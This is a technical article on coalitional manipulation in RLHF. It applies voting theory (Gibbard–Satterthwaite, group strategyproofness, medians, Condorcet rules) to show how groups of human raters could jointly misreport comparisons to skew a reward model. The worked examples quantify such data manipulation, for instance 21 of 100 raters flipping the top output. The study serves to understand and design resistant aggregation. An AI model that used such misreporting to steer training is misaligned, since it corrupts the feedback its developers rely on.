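# Coordinated Misreporting by Human Raters: Coalitional Manipulation and Group Strategyproofness in Preference Aggregation for AI Training

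## Raters, reward models and joint misreporting

In coordinated misreporting, several people who compare an AI model's outputs for training agree to give answers they do not believe, so that the trained model suits all of them better. The idea comes from voting theory, where economists and philosophers have studied false ballots for about fifty years. It applies to AI because developers tune language models on comparisons from many people, who often disagree about what a good answer is. A *rater* is anyone who makes such comparisons (some papers say labeler or annotator), and a *coalition* is a group of raters who agree on what each will report. The raters considered here are real people, each with one identity and their own view of how the model should behave.

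### From comparisons to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well on the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on worked examples and on problems with checkable answers. Lambert places human preferences mainly in the part that shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Some comparisons come from language models instead of people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes constitutional AI, in which humans write a list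 of principles and a language model judges outputs by them.

In the basic form of human feedback, a rater sees a prompt and two outputs and picks the better one, and that choice becomes one line of data. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One output drafts a polite explanation, and the other suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

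A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a score r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

An output has a 50% chance of being chosen over one with an equal score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. Suppose a rater perceives each output's score plus a random error and picks the output that seems to score higher. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the formula gives the rater's exact choice probabilities.

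Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed answers as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the loss

L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(x, chosen output) − r(x, rejected output)),

summed over all comparisons. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Fixing the score of one reference output removes that ambiguity.

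The last step trains the policy, the system's way of choosing outputs. A policy π assigns a probability to every possible output for each prompt. Developers look for the π that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this step, KL measures how far π has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. As Zeng and colleagues show, the best policy has a closed form: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(x, y) / β). A small β lets high-scoring outputs crowd out the rest. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the comparisons themselves, but the human data going in are the same.

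### Why this resembles an election

Suppose raters compare outputs A and B 100 times for the same prompt and choose A 60 times. If the reward model can set the two scores freely, the loss is lowest where σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, which puts A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points. The gap is the same whether every rater leans slightly towards A or 60 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. Pooled training fits one reward model to all raters' comparisons without regard to who made them, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

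The policy step then enlarges the gap. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that is equally likely to produce A or B, the best policy produces A about 58 times as often as B. If the raters firmly disagree, the forty who prefer B have in effect lost a vote.

Conitzer and colleagues trace the problem to RLHF's assumption that everyone's answers reflect one true reward function, apart from noise. When raters' preferences differ, fitting a single reward function combines them in a rather opaque way. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) goes further and describes RLHF as a form of voting in which the loss function acts as the voting rule. The standard Bradley–Terry loss corresponds to the Borda count, which ranks options by their total pairwise wins across all voters and rival options.

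When training is a kind of election, the usual questions about elections apply to it, including whether raters benefit from reporting their preferences honestly.

### Misreports, alone and together

A voting rule takes a ballot from every voter, usually a ranking of the options, and returns an outcome. A misreport is a ballot that differs from the voter's true preferences. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, illustrate it with plurality, the rule under which the option with the most first places wins. Three voters choose among options a, b and c, and ties go to the option earlier in the alphabet. The first voter will rank a first and the second will rank b first. The third prefers c to b and b to a. If she votes honestly, the three options tie and a wins, which is her worst result. She can make b win instead by ranking it first.

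Let R be everyone's true preferences and f(R) the outcome when all report them. The rule f is *strategyproof* if, for every R, no voter i can get an outcome they prefer to f(R) by reporting falsely while the other ballots stay the same. Because the condition covers every possible R, no voter can do better than reporting honestly, whatever the others report, so game theorists call honesty a dominant strategy.

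A group of voters can gain by misreporting even when no member could gain alone. In a plurality vote with the same tie-break and seven voters, suppose three rank a first; two rank b first, then c, then a; and two rank c first, then b, then a. Honest ballots give a the win with three votes. If one supporter of c votes for b instead, a and b tie at three and a still wins. If both do, b wins by four to three, and both of them prefer that to a. This is *coalitional manipulation*, a joint misreport that gives the coalition's members an outcome they prefer to the one honest reports would give.

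*Group strategyproofness* rules out profitable joint misreporting. Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2010) define its two main forms in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions with binary ranges and arbitrary domains*. Let x be the outcome of honest reports and y the outcome after a coalition's joint misreport.

- A rule is weakly group strategyproof if no coalition can ever bring about a y that every member strictly prefers to x.
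- A rule is strongly group strategyproof if no coalition can ever bring about a y that at least one member strictly prefers to x while no member prefers x to y.

The weak and strong forms are equivalent if nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes. They differ when indifference is possible, because a member who does not care about the result can lie to help another. Barberà and colleagues give the example of a rule under which a dictator chooses between x and y, and x is the outcome whenever the dictator is indifferent. A friend who wants y can ask an indifferent dictator to claim a preference for y. The friend gains and the dictator loses nothing, so the rule satisfies the weak form but violates the strong one. Manjunath (2012), in *Group strategy-proofness and voting between two alternatives*, proved that with more than two voters and only two options, just two families of rules satisfy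 the strong form: constant rules, which ignore the ballots, and consensus rules, which keep to a default unless everyone with a preference wants the other option.

Both forms imply ordinary strategyproofness because a coalition may have one member, as Berga and Moreno (2020) note in *Preference Reversal and Group Strategy-Proofness*. Therefore, if no acceptable rule can resist lone misreporters, none can resist groups.

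These definitions need adapting for RLHF because even an honest rater's answers are partly random. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives each rater a true reward function. An honest rater's answers are drawn from the Bradley–Terry probabilities under that function, while a misreporting rater's answers are drawn from the probabilities under a different one. The paper defines misreporting by these probabilities rather than by individual answers because a rater who flipped single answers after the fact might only be correcting noise.

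Kleine Buening and colleagues model each rater as wanting a policy with high expected reward under the rater's own true reward function. The reward model's scores matter to raters only through their effect on the policy. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can increase their expected reward by misreporting, whatever data the other raters supply, and ε-strategyproof if misreporting can increase it by at most ε. The paper shows that existing methods are not exactly strategyproof. Both definitions consider one rater misreporting at a time. The coalitional versions let several raters adopt false reward functions together and compare each member's expected reward before and after.

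### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The central result about individual misreports is an impossibility theorem, which the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It concerns voting rules that meet these conditions:

- the rule always returns exactly one winner, without using chance;
- there are at least three options, and each of them wins under some set of ballots;
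- voters may hold any ranking of the options.

Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one fixed voter's favourite wins whatever the others report. Under every other rule, some voter can manipulate the outcome in some situation. The theorem does not establish how often such situations arise or how easily a voter could recognise one.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a more general theorem about games in which players can make any kind of move, not just submit a ranking. Apart from trivial cases, no such game gives every player a dominant strategy whatever their preferences. The general theorem matters here because raters choose between pairs and seldom rank everything.

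The theorem depends heavily on the condition that voters may hold any ranking. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with ratings from 0 to 10. Two raters think an output deserves a 6 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system takes the average, honest ratings yield 5, and the third rater can pull the result down to 4 by reporting 0. If the system takes the median, the result is 6 whether the third rater reports 3 or 0. The median is strategyproof here, provided each rater wants only to bring the result as close as possible to one ideal rating. Such single-peaked preferences are a small part of all possible rankings, so the theorem does not cover them.

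Randomisation is less help in preventing manipulation. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied rules that turn ballots into probabilities, which is closer to what a policy is. Defining strategyproofness for such rules requires a view of how voters compare lotteries. Someone who ranks a over b over c might value them at 3, 2 and 0 and prefer b for certain to a coin flip between a and c, or might value them at 3, 1 and 0 and prefer the coin flip. The standard definition requires honesty to maximise expected value under every set of values that fits the voter's ranking. As Conitzer and Walsh state the result, a strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either lets at most one voter affect the outcome or allows at most two options ever to win. Letting a randomly chosen voter decide the outcome meets the definition,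 and so does holding a majority vote between two randomly chosen options.

### Noise, sabotage and false accounts

Wrong answers can also enter the data without a coalition. Honest raters add random noise when they are inconsistent or make mistakes, but their errors serve no common aim. An adversary, whom researchers usually model as corrupting some fraction of the data, wants the trained model to be bad, whereas a coalition's members want a model they like better and will not misreport if doing so leaves them worse off. A person with many accounts can submit many ratings that reflect one set of preferences without needing anyone's agreement. Voting theorists study this problem separately, under the name false-name-proofness.

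### How a reward model differs from a vote

The theorems above are about elections, and RLHF differs from an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two. Four of the differences matter for joint misreporting.

In the standard theory of voting, every voter's ballot covers every candidate. In RLHF, however, a rater compares outputs for only a small, often hand-picked set of prompts. Only a few raters see any given output, so a particular rater may never judge it.

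Raters' answers are noisy. Voting theory treats a ballot as an exact statement of what the voter chose to report, whereas the Bradley–Terry model treats each comparison as a random draw. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to text summaries, raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% for random answers. Agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Taking the majority answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers only from 72% to 77%.

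A reward model must be able to score any output to any prompt, including prompts that no rater has seen. Dai and Fleisig compare this to an election that measures the merit of future candidates as well as those on the ballot. In the simplest mathematical version, which both they and Kleine Buening and colleagues use, the model represents each output as a list of numerical features and scores it with a weighted sum of them. Fitting the model to comparisons means estimating the weights, which then apply to every new output.

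RLHF produces a policy that assigns a probability to every output for every prompt, whereas an election produces one winner or a short list of winners. A rater's satisfaction with the policy is an average over all prompts and outputs, so a rater can do well on some prompts and badly on others, and can slightly prefer one policy to another without either being a win or a loss.

Researchers disagree about how much protection these differences give. Dai and Fleisig regard strategyproofness as "a less pressing concern" when there are so many options and the result is a scoring function. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to rules learned from data, so a deterministic learned rule that can return any of the options and has no dictator remains manipulable in principle.

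## When a rule that resists individuals also resists groups

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out strategyproof rules when only two options can win, or when voters' preferences follow some pattern, such as having a single peak. Some of these rules also resist coalitions, but others can be manipulated by as few as two people working together. Whether a strategyproof rule resists coalitions depends largely on what preferences voters may have.

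### Majority vote between two options

Suppose A and B face a majority vote in which ties go to A. If honest ballots make A win, a coalition whose members all prefer B cannot change the result, because their honest ballots are already votes for B and misreporting can only take votes away from it. The same reasoning applies if B wins and the coalition prefers A, and it applies to other thresholds, such as two thirds. Majority vote between two options is therefore group strategyproof in the weak form.

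Majority vote fails the strong form of group strategyproofness because an indifferent voter can tip a close election as a favour to others, which is why it is not on Manjunath's short list.

### The median on a line

Suppose the options are points on a line, such as possible sizes of a budget. Each voter has an ideal point, or peak, and prefers the nearer of any two options on the same side of it. Voters may rank options on opposite sides of the peak in any order. Each of n voters reports a peak, where n is odd, and the rule returns the median report. Let m be the median when everyone is honest.

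Suppose a coalition's joint misreport moves the outcome to the right, from m to m′, and every member prefers m′. A voter whose peak is at m or to its left prefers m to m′, because m is nearer, so every member's peak must lie to the right of m. At least (n + 1)/2 voters have peaks at m or to its left. None of them belongs to the coalition, so they still report those peaks, and more than half of the reports remain at m or to its left. The new median therefore cannot lie to the right of m, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument with left and right swapped rules out a move to the left.

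With peaks at 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9, for example, the outcome is 4. The voters at 7 and 9 want a larger number, but the median stays at 4 even if each reports a million. If either reports less than 4, the outcome falls.

The proof also covers the strong form if every voter has a peak. A voter whose peak is at m or to its left would be strictly worse off at m′, so a coalition that harms none of its members cannot include such a voter.

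### Generalized medians

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family of rules. *On the different forms of individual and group strategic behaviour* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2017) states his theorem for rules that treat all voters alike and can return every option. If preferences are single-peaked, such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it returns the median of the n reported peaks and n − 1 phantom voters, which are points the designer fixes in advance. The total, 2n − 1, is odd, so the median is always a single point.

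Where the phantoms are placed determines the rule. If they are all at the far left, they fill the first n − 1 places in the order, and the outcome is the lowest reported peak. If they are all at the far right, the outcome is the highest reported peak. When n is odd, placing half at each end gives the ordinary median. With two voters and one phantom at p, the outcome is p if the two reported peaks lie on opposite sides of it, and otherwise the peak nearer to p.

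Barberà (2008) notes in *Group strategy-proof social choice functions* that all these rules are also group strategyproof. The proof is the same as for the ordinary median, except that it counts phantoms along with voters. At least n of the 2n − 1 points lie at the outcome or to its left, and each belongs either to a phantom, which never moves, or to a voter who does not want to move the outcome right.

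Indifferent voters can help a group manipulate the outcome here, just as they can in a two-option vote. Suppose one voter's peak is at 0, another's is at 1, and a third is indifferent and, if honest, declares no peak. If the rule picks the median of the declared peaks, or the lower of the two middle peaks when there is an even number, the honest outcome is 0. The third voter can change it to 1 by claiming a peak at 1 as a favour to the second.

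De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, showed that on an interval with at least three voters, only what they call target rules with a default allow every point to win and satisfy the strong form for individuals and pairs. The designer picks a target point, and the rule returns it if it lies between the lowest and highest declared peaks. Otherwise the rule returns the declared peak nearest to the target, or a default if everyone is indifferent. An indifferent voter who invents a peak can only widen the range of peaks, which can only bring the outcome closer to the target, and no voter with a peak gains from that. The drawback is that the number of voters on each side of the target no longer matters, so one voter on the left balances ninety-nine on the right.

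### Sequential inclusion

For single-peaked preferences, any rule in Moulin's family that resists individuals also resists groups. In *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (2010), Barberà, Berga and Moreno gave a general condition on preferences, called sequential inclusion, that makes this happen.

The idea is to switch the members of a coalition to their false ballots one at a time. Suppose a rule is strategyproof, the honest outcome is z, and Ann and Ben can misreport together to get y, which both prefer to z. Ann switches first, and the outcome becomes some option w, which may be z itself. Because the rule is strategyproof, Ann cannot like w better than z. Now suppose Ben prefers y to every option that Ann ranks at or below z. Then he prefers y to w, so he gains by misreporting alone when he switches and the outcome moves from w to y. No strategyproof rule allows that, so Ann and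 Ben cannot have had a profitable joint misreport.

Sequential inclusion guarantees that a suitable order of switching always exists. Let R be the voters' true preferences, and consider everyone who prefers y to z. Person i can go before person j if

L(i, z) ⊂ L*(j, y),

where L(i, z) is the set of options that i ranks no higher than z, and L*(j, y) is the set of options that j ranks strictly below y. The preferences R satisfy sequential inclusion if two things hold for every pair of options y and z. Of any two people who prefer y to z, at least one can go before the other, and the resulting order contains no cycles. If every set of preferences that voters may have satisfies the condition, then every strategyproof rule for those preferences is weakly group strategyproof.

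The same argument, repeated, covers larger coalitions. After the first member switches, everyone left in the coalition prefers y to the new outcome w, so the condition applied to y and w determines who can switch next. The last member would then gain by switching alone, which is impossible.

Single-peaked preferences satisfy the condition. Among the people who prefer y to z, those who rank the fewest options at or below z go first. Single-dipped preferences, where each person has a worst point and wants the outcome far from it, also satisfy the condition. Residents might have such preferences when a town chooses a site for a waste plant. Because the condition applies to each set of preferences separately, it still holds if some single-peaked preferences never occur.

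Sequential inclusion is also close to necessary. Barberà shows that a range of preferences must satisfy it if every strategyproof rule resists groups on that range and on every narrower range within it.

### Rules with at most three possible outcomes

Sequential inclusion always holds when there are only three options, x, y and z. Among the people who prefer y to z, those who rank x above z go first. The only option they rank at or below z is z itself, which everyone in the group ranks below y. The rest of the group rank x at or below z, so they prefer y to both x and z and can follow in any order. So any strategyproof rule with at most three possible outcomes is weakly group strategyproof, whatever preferences voters may have.

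The result excludes any three-outcome rule that some group can manipulate but no individual ever can. The earlier plurality example, in which two voters could gain only by acting together, is consistent with this result because a lone voter can manipulate plurality under other preferences.

Barberà gives a version for more outcomes. Suppose a rule has k possible outcomes and depends only on how voters rank those outcomes. If no coalition of up to k − 2 members can manipulate it, then no coalition of any size can. With four outcomes, checking individuals and pairs is enough.

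Rao, Basile and Rao (2021), in *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness*, prove the three-outcome result in a different way that also allows for indifference. Their proof uses a property called preference reversal. With strict rankings, a rule has this property if, whenever a change of ballots moves the outcome from x to y, at least one voter has switched from ranking x above y to ranking y above x. Berga and Moreno had shown that any rule with this property is group strategyproof. If a coalition could benefit by moving the outcome from x to y, its members would all already rank y above x, so none of them could have made that switch, and no one outside the coalition changed their ballot. Rao and colleagues prove, by induction on the number of voters, that a strategyproof rule with at most three outcomes always has the property. They extend the result to any number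 of outcomes if voters may hold every possible ranking, or every single-peaked one.

### Two people who can gain together in a plane

For decisions with more than one dimension, a natural extension of the median is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median separately on each dimension. Some proposals for RLHF apply it to estimates of raters' reward functions. It resists manipulation by a single rater but not by a coordinated pair.

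Suppose three people are choosing a point in the plane, and each wants it as close as possible to their own ideal. Ann's ideal is (1, 0), Ben's is (0, 1) and Carol's is (0, 0). On each coordinate, two of the three honest reports are 0, so the median is 0 and the outcome is (0, 0). That outcome is at distance 1 from both Ann's ideal and Ben's.

Ann cannot get a better outcome by misreporting alone. Ben and Carol both report 0 on the first coordinate, so the median there is 0 whatever she reports. On the second coordinate she can only move the outcome upwards, away from her ideal. The same is true of Ben with the coordinates swapped. But if Ann and Ben both report (1/2, 1/2), two of the three reports on each coordinate are 1/2, and the outcome moves to (1/2, 1/2). Ann's and Ben's distances from their ideals each fall from 1 to √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.71, while Carol's rises from 0 to 0.71.

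Each of them accepts a loss on one coordinate for an equal gain on the other. Both benefit because one large gap produces a greater straight-line distance than two smaller gaps with the same total. If both report (t, t), with t between 0 and 1, each ends up at distance √((1 − t)² + t²), which is always below 1 and smallest at t = 1/2.

Switching the reports one at a time shows where the earlier argument fails. If Ann alone reports (1/2, 1/2), the outcome becomes (0, 1/2). She is worse off, which is consistent with strategyproofness. Ben is now at distance 0.5, and completing the agreement would move the outcome to (1/2, 1/2) and leave him worse off, at distance 0.71. Neither switch benefits the person who makes it, and the same is true if Ben switches first.

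Barberà describes a similar failure when a club votes on new members. The club has two members and admits any candidate whom at least one of them supports. There are two candidates, a and b. One member's preferred outcome is admitting a alone, followed by nobody, then both, then b alone. The other member has the same preferences with a and b exchanged. Honest voting admits both candidates. If neither member supports anyone, the club admits nobody, which both members prefer to admitting both candidates. Neither member can gain by misreporting alone, since withdrawing support from a favourite leaves only the other candidate admitted, the outcome that member likes least.

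### The impossibility in Euclidean space

One might hope to repair the coordinate-wise median, or to replace it with a better rule. For the plane and all higher dimensions, a theorem excludes this. Bordes and co-authors proved it for ordinary Euclidean distance in work first presented in 1990 and published in 2011. Tang, Yu and Zhao (2020), in *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space*, extended it to other distances. Their version has these conditions:

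- the space has at least two dimensions, and any point in it may be a person's ideal or the outcome;
- each person wants the outcome as near as possible to their ideal, under a strictly convex distance, which means that a detour off the straight line between two points is always longer than the line itself;
- the rule returns one point, without using chance;
- if everyone reports the same point, the rule returns that point;
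- the rule is weakly group strategyproof.

Only dictatorships, in which the outcome is always the point that one fixed person reports, meet all of these conditions. The fourth condition, unanimity, is weak, since for a deterministic strategyproof rule it is equivalent to requiring that every point can be the outcome.

The proof starts with two people. If the outcome lay off the straight line between their ideals, some point on the line would be nearer to both. By unanimity, they would get that point if both reported it. So the outcome must lie on that line.

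Suppose the outcome lies strictly between the two ideals, at y. If Ann changes her report to y, the outcome must stay at y, because otherwise a person in her position whose true ideal was y could gain by reporting Ann's old point. The outcome now matches Ann's report but not Ben's. Tang and colleagues show that if this happens even once, the outcome always matches Ann's report. But then the outcome could not have been y when she reported her true ideal. The only remaining possibility is that the outcome always matches the same person's report.

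This last step needs a second dimension. On a line, a rule can always return whichever report is further left, sometimes Ann's and sometimes Ben's. In a plane, one report can move around the other, and the argument follows that movement step by step. For more than two people, the proof treats groups as blocs and uses induction.

The theorem applies to every rule, but only if the rule must resist coalitions under every possible arrangement of ideal points. If everyone's ideal lies along one known line through the space, the designer can use a median along that line. City-block distance, which adds up the differences on each coordinate, is also not covered by the theorem because it is not strictly convex. Under that measure, Ann and Ben would gain nothing from their agreement because each is at distance 1 before and after.

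Yet a group can sometimes manipulate the coordinate-wise median even when its members judge outcomes by city-block distance. Suppose five people have ideals in three dimensions, one each at (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and two at (0, 0, 0). Honest reports give (0, 0, 0), which is at distance 2 from each of the first three people. If those three all report (1, 1, 1), the outcome becomes (1, 1, 1), which is at distance 1 from each of them.

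### What randomisation adds in space

Tang and colleagues also studied rules that return a lottery over points, assuming that people care about their expected distance from the outcome. Randomisation allows slightly more. They also require the rule to be translation-invariant, meaning that if every report shifts by the same amount, the outcome does too. Under every unanimous, translation-invariant and weakly group strategyproof rule, all possible outcomes lie on the line segment between the reports of two fixed people. One such rule ignores everyone else's report and returns the first person's point with probability 1/4, the second person's with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2.

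Without translation invariance, they prove only that, for any given reports, the rule returns either a single point or a lottery along the segment between two people's reports. The pair may change with the reports. They construct an odd-looking rule in which the first person's position relative to a fixed boundary determines who the second person is.

If a rule draws one person at random and uses that person's ideal, no individual can manipulate it, but it is not group strategyproof. With Ann, Ben and Carol placed as before and each equally likely to be drawn, Ann's expected distance is (0 + √2 + 1)/3, or about 0.80. Ben's is the same, and Carol's is about 0.67. If all three report the average of their ideals, (1/3, 1/3), they get that point for certain. Ann's and Ben's distances fall to about 0.75 and Carol's to about 0.47, because a point between their ideals replaces a random choice among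 them.

Full protection against coalitions can therefore lead to outcomes much farther from people's ideals than necessary. Tang and colleagues measure this by dividing the total distance from everyone's ideal by the smallest total that any point could achieve. Under a dictatorship among n people, this ratio can reach n − 1. Under the permitted lotteries, the worst-case ratio is at least n/2 − 1, and the rule with the midpoint keeps it to at most n/2. For 100 people, the worst-case total is 99 times the smallest possible under a dictatorship and about 50 times under the best permitted lottery.

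### Lotteries over a list of options

The results for voters who rank a list of options follow a similar pattern. Gibbard's 1977 paper also contains two results about efficient lotteries. If a strategyproof rule never gives a chance to an option that everyone ranks below some other option, it must be a lottery over dictatorships, which draws a voter with fixed probabilities and picks that voter's favourite. If a strategyproof rule must meet the stricter requirement of never choosing a lottery when all the voters would prefer another, it must have a single dictator.

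The stricter requirement is closely related to resisting the coalition of all voters. Salvador Barberà proved the corresponding theorem for groups in 1979, and *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) restates it. If there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, every group strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, provided that each option wins with certainty under some set of ballots. This condition excludes rules such as a majority vote between two randomly drawn options, because even an option that every voter ranks first loses if it isn't drawn.

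Letting a randomly drawn voter decide does not resist groups. In a group of three, one voter's true ranking is c, a, b and the other two voters' is b, a, c. If each is equally likely to be drawn and all report truthfully, c wins with probability 1/3 and b with probability 2/3. If all three instead report a as their first choice, a wins for certain. Suppose each voter values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9 and their last at 0. The joint misreport then raises the first voter's expected value from 0.33 to 0.9 and the other two voters' from 0.67 to 0.9.

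The gain depends on how much the voters like the compromise. If they valued a at only 0.1, none of them would want the change. Brandt and colleagues count a coalition as able to manipulate if each member would gain from the false reports under some set of values consistent with that member's ranking. The theorem therefore shows that random dictatorship is open to manipulation under some values, but not how common those values are.

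### Preferences with a Condorcet winner

Restricting which preferences voters can have allows better rules here too. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a pairwise majority vote. Brandt and colleagues cite strong evidence that real elections usually have one. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, a Condorcet winner always exists, and it is the median of the voters' favorite options.

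When there are at least three voters and three options, and the possible sets of strict rankings are all those with a Condorcet winner, only two kinds of rule are group strategyproof and let every option win for certain. These are dictatorships and the Condorcet rule, which always returns the Condorcet winner. The Condorcet rule resists groups because it has the preference reversal property. If the winner changes from c to d, the majority has changed from preferring c to preferring d, so at least one voter must have switched from ranking c above d to ranking d above c. If a coalition caused the change by misreporting, that voter is a member who truly prefers c and is worse off.

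Some rules resist individuals but not groups. With an odd number of voters, every mixture of the Condorcet rule and random dictatorship resists individuals. For example, a rule could return the Condorcet winner 90% of the time and a random voter's favourite the other 10%. Such mixtures fail against groups because, as with random dictatorship, the voters may all prefer a guaranteed compromise to the gamble. If the random part is small, however, voters who already expect their favourite to win will agree to the compromise only if they like it almost as much as their favourite.

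The Condorcet rule's resistance to manipulation depends on both the true and the reported rankings having a Condorcet winner. Suppose Ann ranks a over b over c, Ben ranks b over c over a, and Carol ranks c over b over a. Option b beats both others by two votes to one. If Carol instead reports c over a over b, the majorities form a cycle: a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The rule must still return something, and if it returns c, Carol has obtained her favourite by misreporting on her own.

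The problem remains whatever the rule returns in a cycle. Suppose the three rankings in the cycle are the voters' true ones and the rule returns a. Ben and Carol both prefer c to a, and Carol already ranks c first. If Ben also ranks c first, c becomes the Condorcet winner and he gains. In any cycle, some majority prefers another option to the one returned and can make it the Condorcet winner by ranking it first. Brandt and colleagues use this argument to prove that only dictatorships are group strategyproof once the permitted rankings include even one case in which every option loses to some other by a majority.

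## Joint misranking in reward models trained on pooled comparisons

The Bradley–Terry loss corresponds to the Borda count only under certain conditions. When those conditions hold, a group can manipulate the fitted scores by ranking a strong rival below options its members like even less.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose raters compare every pair of outputs to a prompt equally often, and the reward model can give each output any score. Let p(a, c) be the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins. The loss is then proportional to

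L = − Σ [p(a, c) log σ(r(a) − r(c)) + p(c, a) log σ(r(c) − r(a))],

summed over all pairs. A small increase in r(a) changes each term involving a at the rate σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c), which is the predicted win rate minus the observed one. At the minimum these rates add up to zero, so for every output a

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over all other outputs c.

The fitted model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for each output as the raters gave it. Suppose r(a) is greater than r(b). The model then predicts more wins for a than for b against any third output, and it predicts that a wins more than half of the comparisons between the two. So a's predicted total is higher than b's, and so is its observed total. Ranking outputs by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, which is the Borda count.

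Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for data with what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as a rater's identity. Their proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a score for each option that can be set independently of the others. It also covers fits that penalize large scores.

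They illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Comparisons record which output a rater prefers but not how strongly, so training on these users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though the students who need this information benefit from it far more than the others benefit from its absence.

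The paper also points out that raters may have an incentive to misreport. It bases this on the voting literature, where the Borda count's vulnerability to misreporting is well known, and its experiments do not include strategic raters.

### A hundred raters and three outputs

Suppose 100 raters each compare all three pairs of outputs a, b and c. Sixty rank a over b over c, and forty rank b over a over c. If everyone reports honestly, a wins 60% of its comparisons with b and all of its comparisons with c, so its average win rate is 80%. The average for b is 70%.

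The forty who favour b now agree to rank a last. They still truthfully report that they prefer b to both a and c, but they falsely choose c over a. This lowers a's average to 0.60 and leaves b's at 0.70.

The table shows the fitted rewards, with a's reward set to 0, and the resulting policy when β = 0.1 and the starting model is equally likely to produce each output.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
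| Average win rate, honest | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Fitted reward, honest | 0 | −0.41 | no finite value |
| Share of policy's outputs, honest | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Average win rate, after misreport | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Fitted reward, after misreport | 0 | 0.31 | −1.24 |
| Share of policy's outputs, after misreport | 4.5% | 95.5% | almost 0% |

A policy that only maximised reward would switch from always producing a to always producing b, even though 60 of the 100 raters still say they prefer a to b.

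In the honest data c never wins, so lowering its score always improves the fit, and no finite fit exists. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives the general condition for one to exist. A penalty on large scores keeps the fit finite. If developers add 0.005 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss above, the rewards for a, b and c are 1.61, 1.23 and −2.84 on the honest data and 0.31, 0.60 and −0.91 after the misreport.

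Each defector lowers a's average win rate by 0.005. Twenty defectors produce a tie, and 21 put b first. Every defector also has some effect on the policy's outputs, which shift gradually because training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. One defector reduces a's share of the outputs from 98.3% to 97.8%, ten reduce it to 86%, and 21 reduce it to 46%.

Fewer defectors are needed if there are more poor outputs. Suppose there are five outputs like c instead of one, and defectors place a below all five. Output a then loses five comparisons per defector instead of one, and five defectors out of 100 are enough to put b first.

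Misreporting also carries a risk for the coalition, because it raises the score of c, which all its members like least. This hardly matters at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the policy trained on honest reports produces a 60% of the time and b 40%, while the one trained after the misreport produces b 51% of the time, a 38% and c 11%. If members value b at 1 and c at 0, they gain only if they value a at less than about 0.51. The sixty can retaliate by placing b last. If both groups misreport in full, a wins again with an average of 0.60, and c comes second with 0.50, although every rater truly prefers b to c.

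### When raters compare some pairs more often than others

When the numbers of comparisons are unequal, the fitted model still predicts the observed total number of wins for each output, but its ranking may not follow average win rates. An output may have a high average only because raters mostly compared it with weak outputs, and the fit corrects for this.

In the 100-rater example, suppose raters compare a with c only w times as often as they compare the other pairs, and let q be the share of raters who defect. If a and b tie, the condition for b is 0.5 + σ(r(b) − r(c)) = 1.4, so both outputs have a predicted win rate of 0.9 against c. The condition for a is then 0.5 + 0.9w = 0.6 + w(1 − q), which gives

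q = 0.1 × (1 + 1/w).

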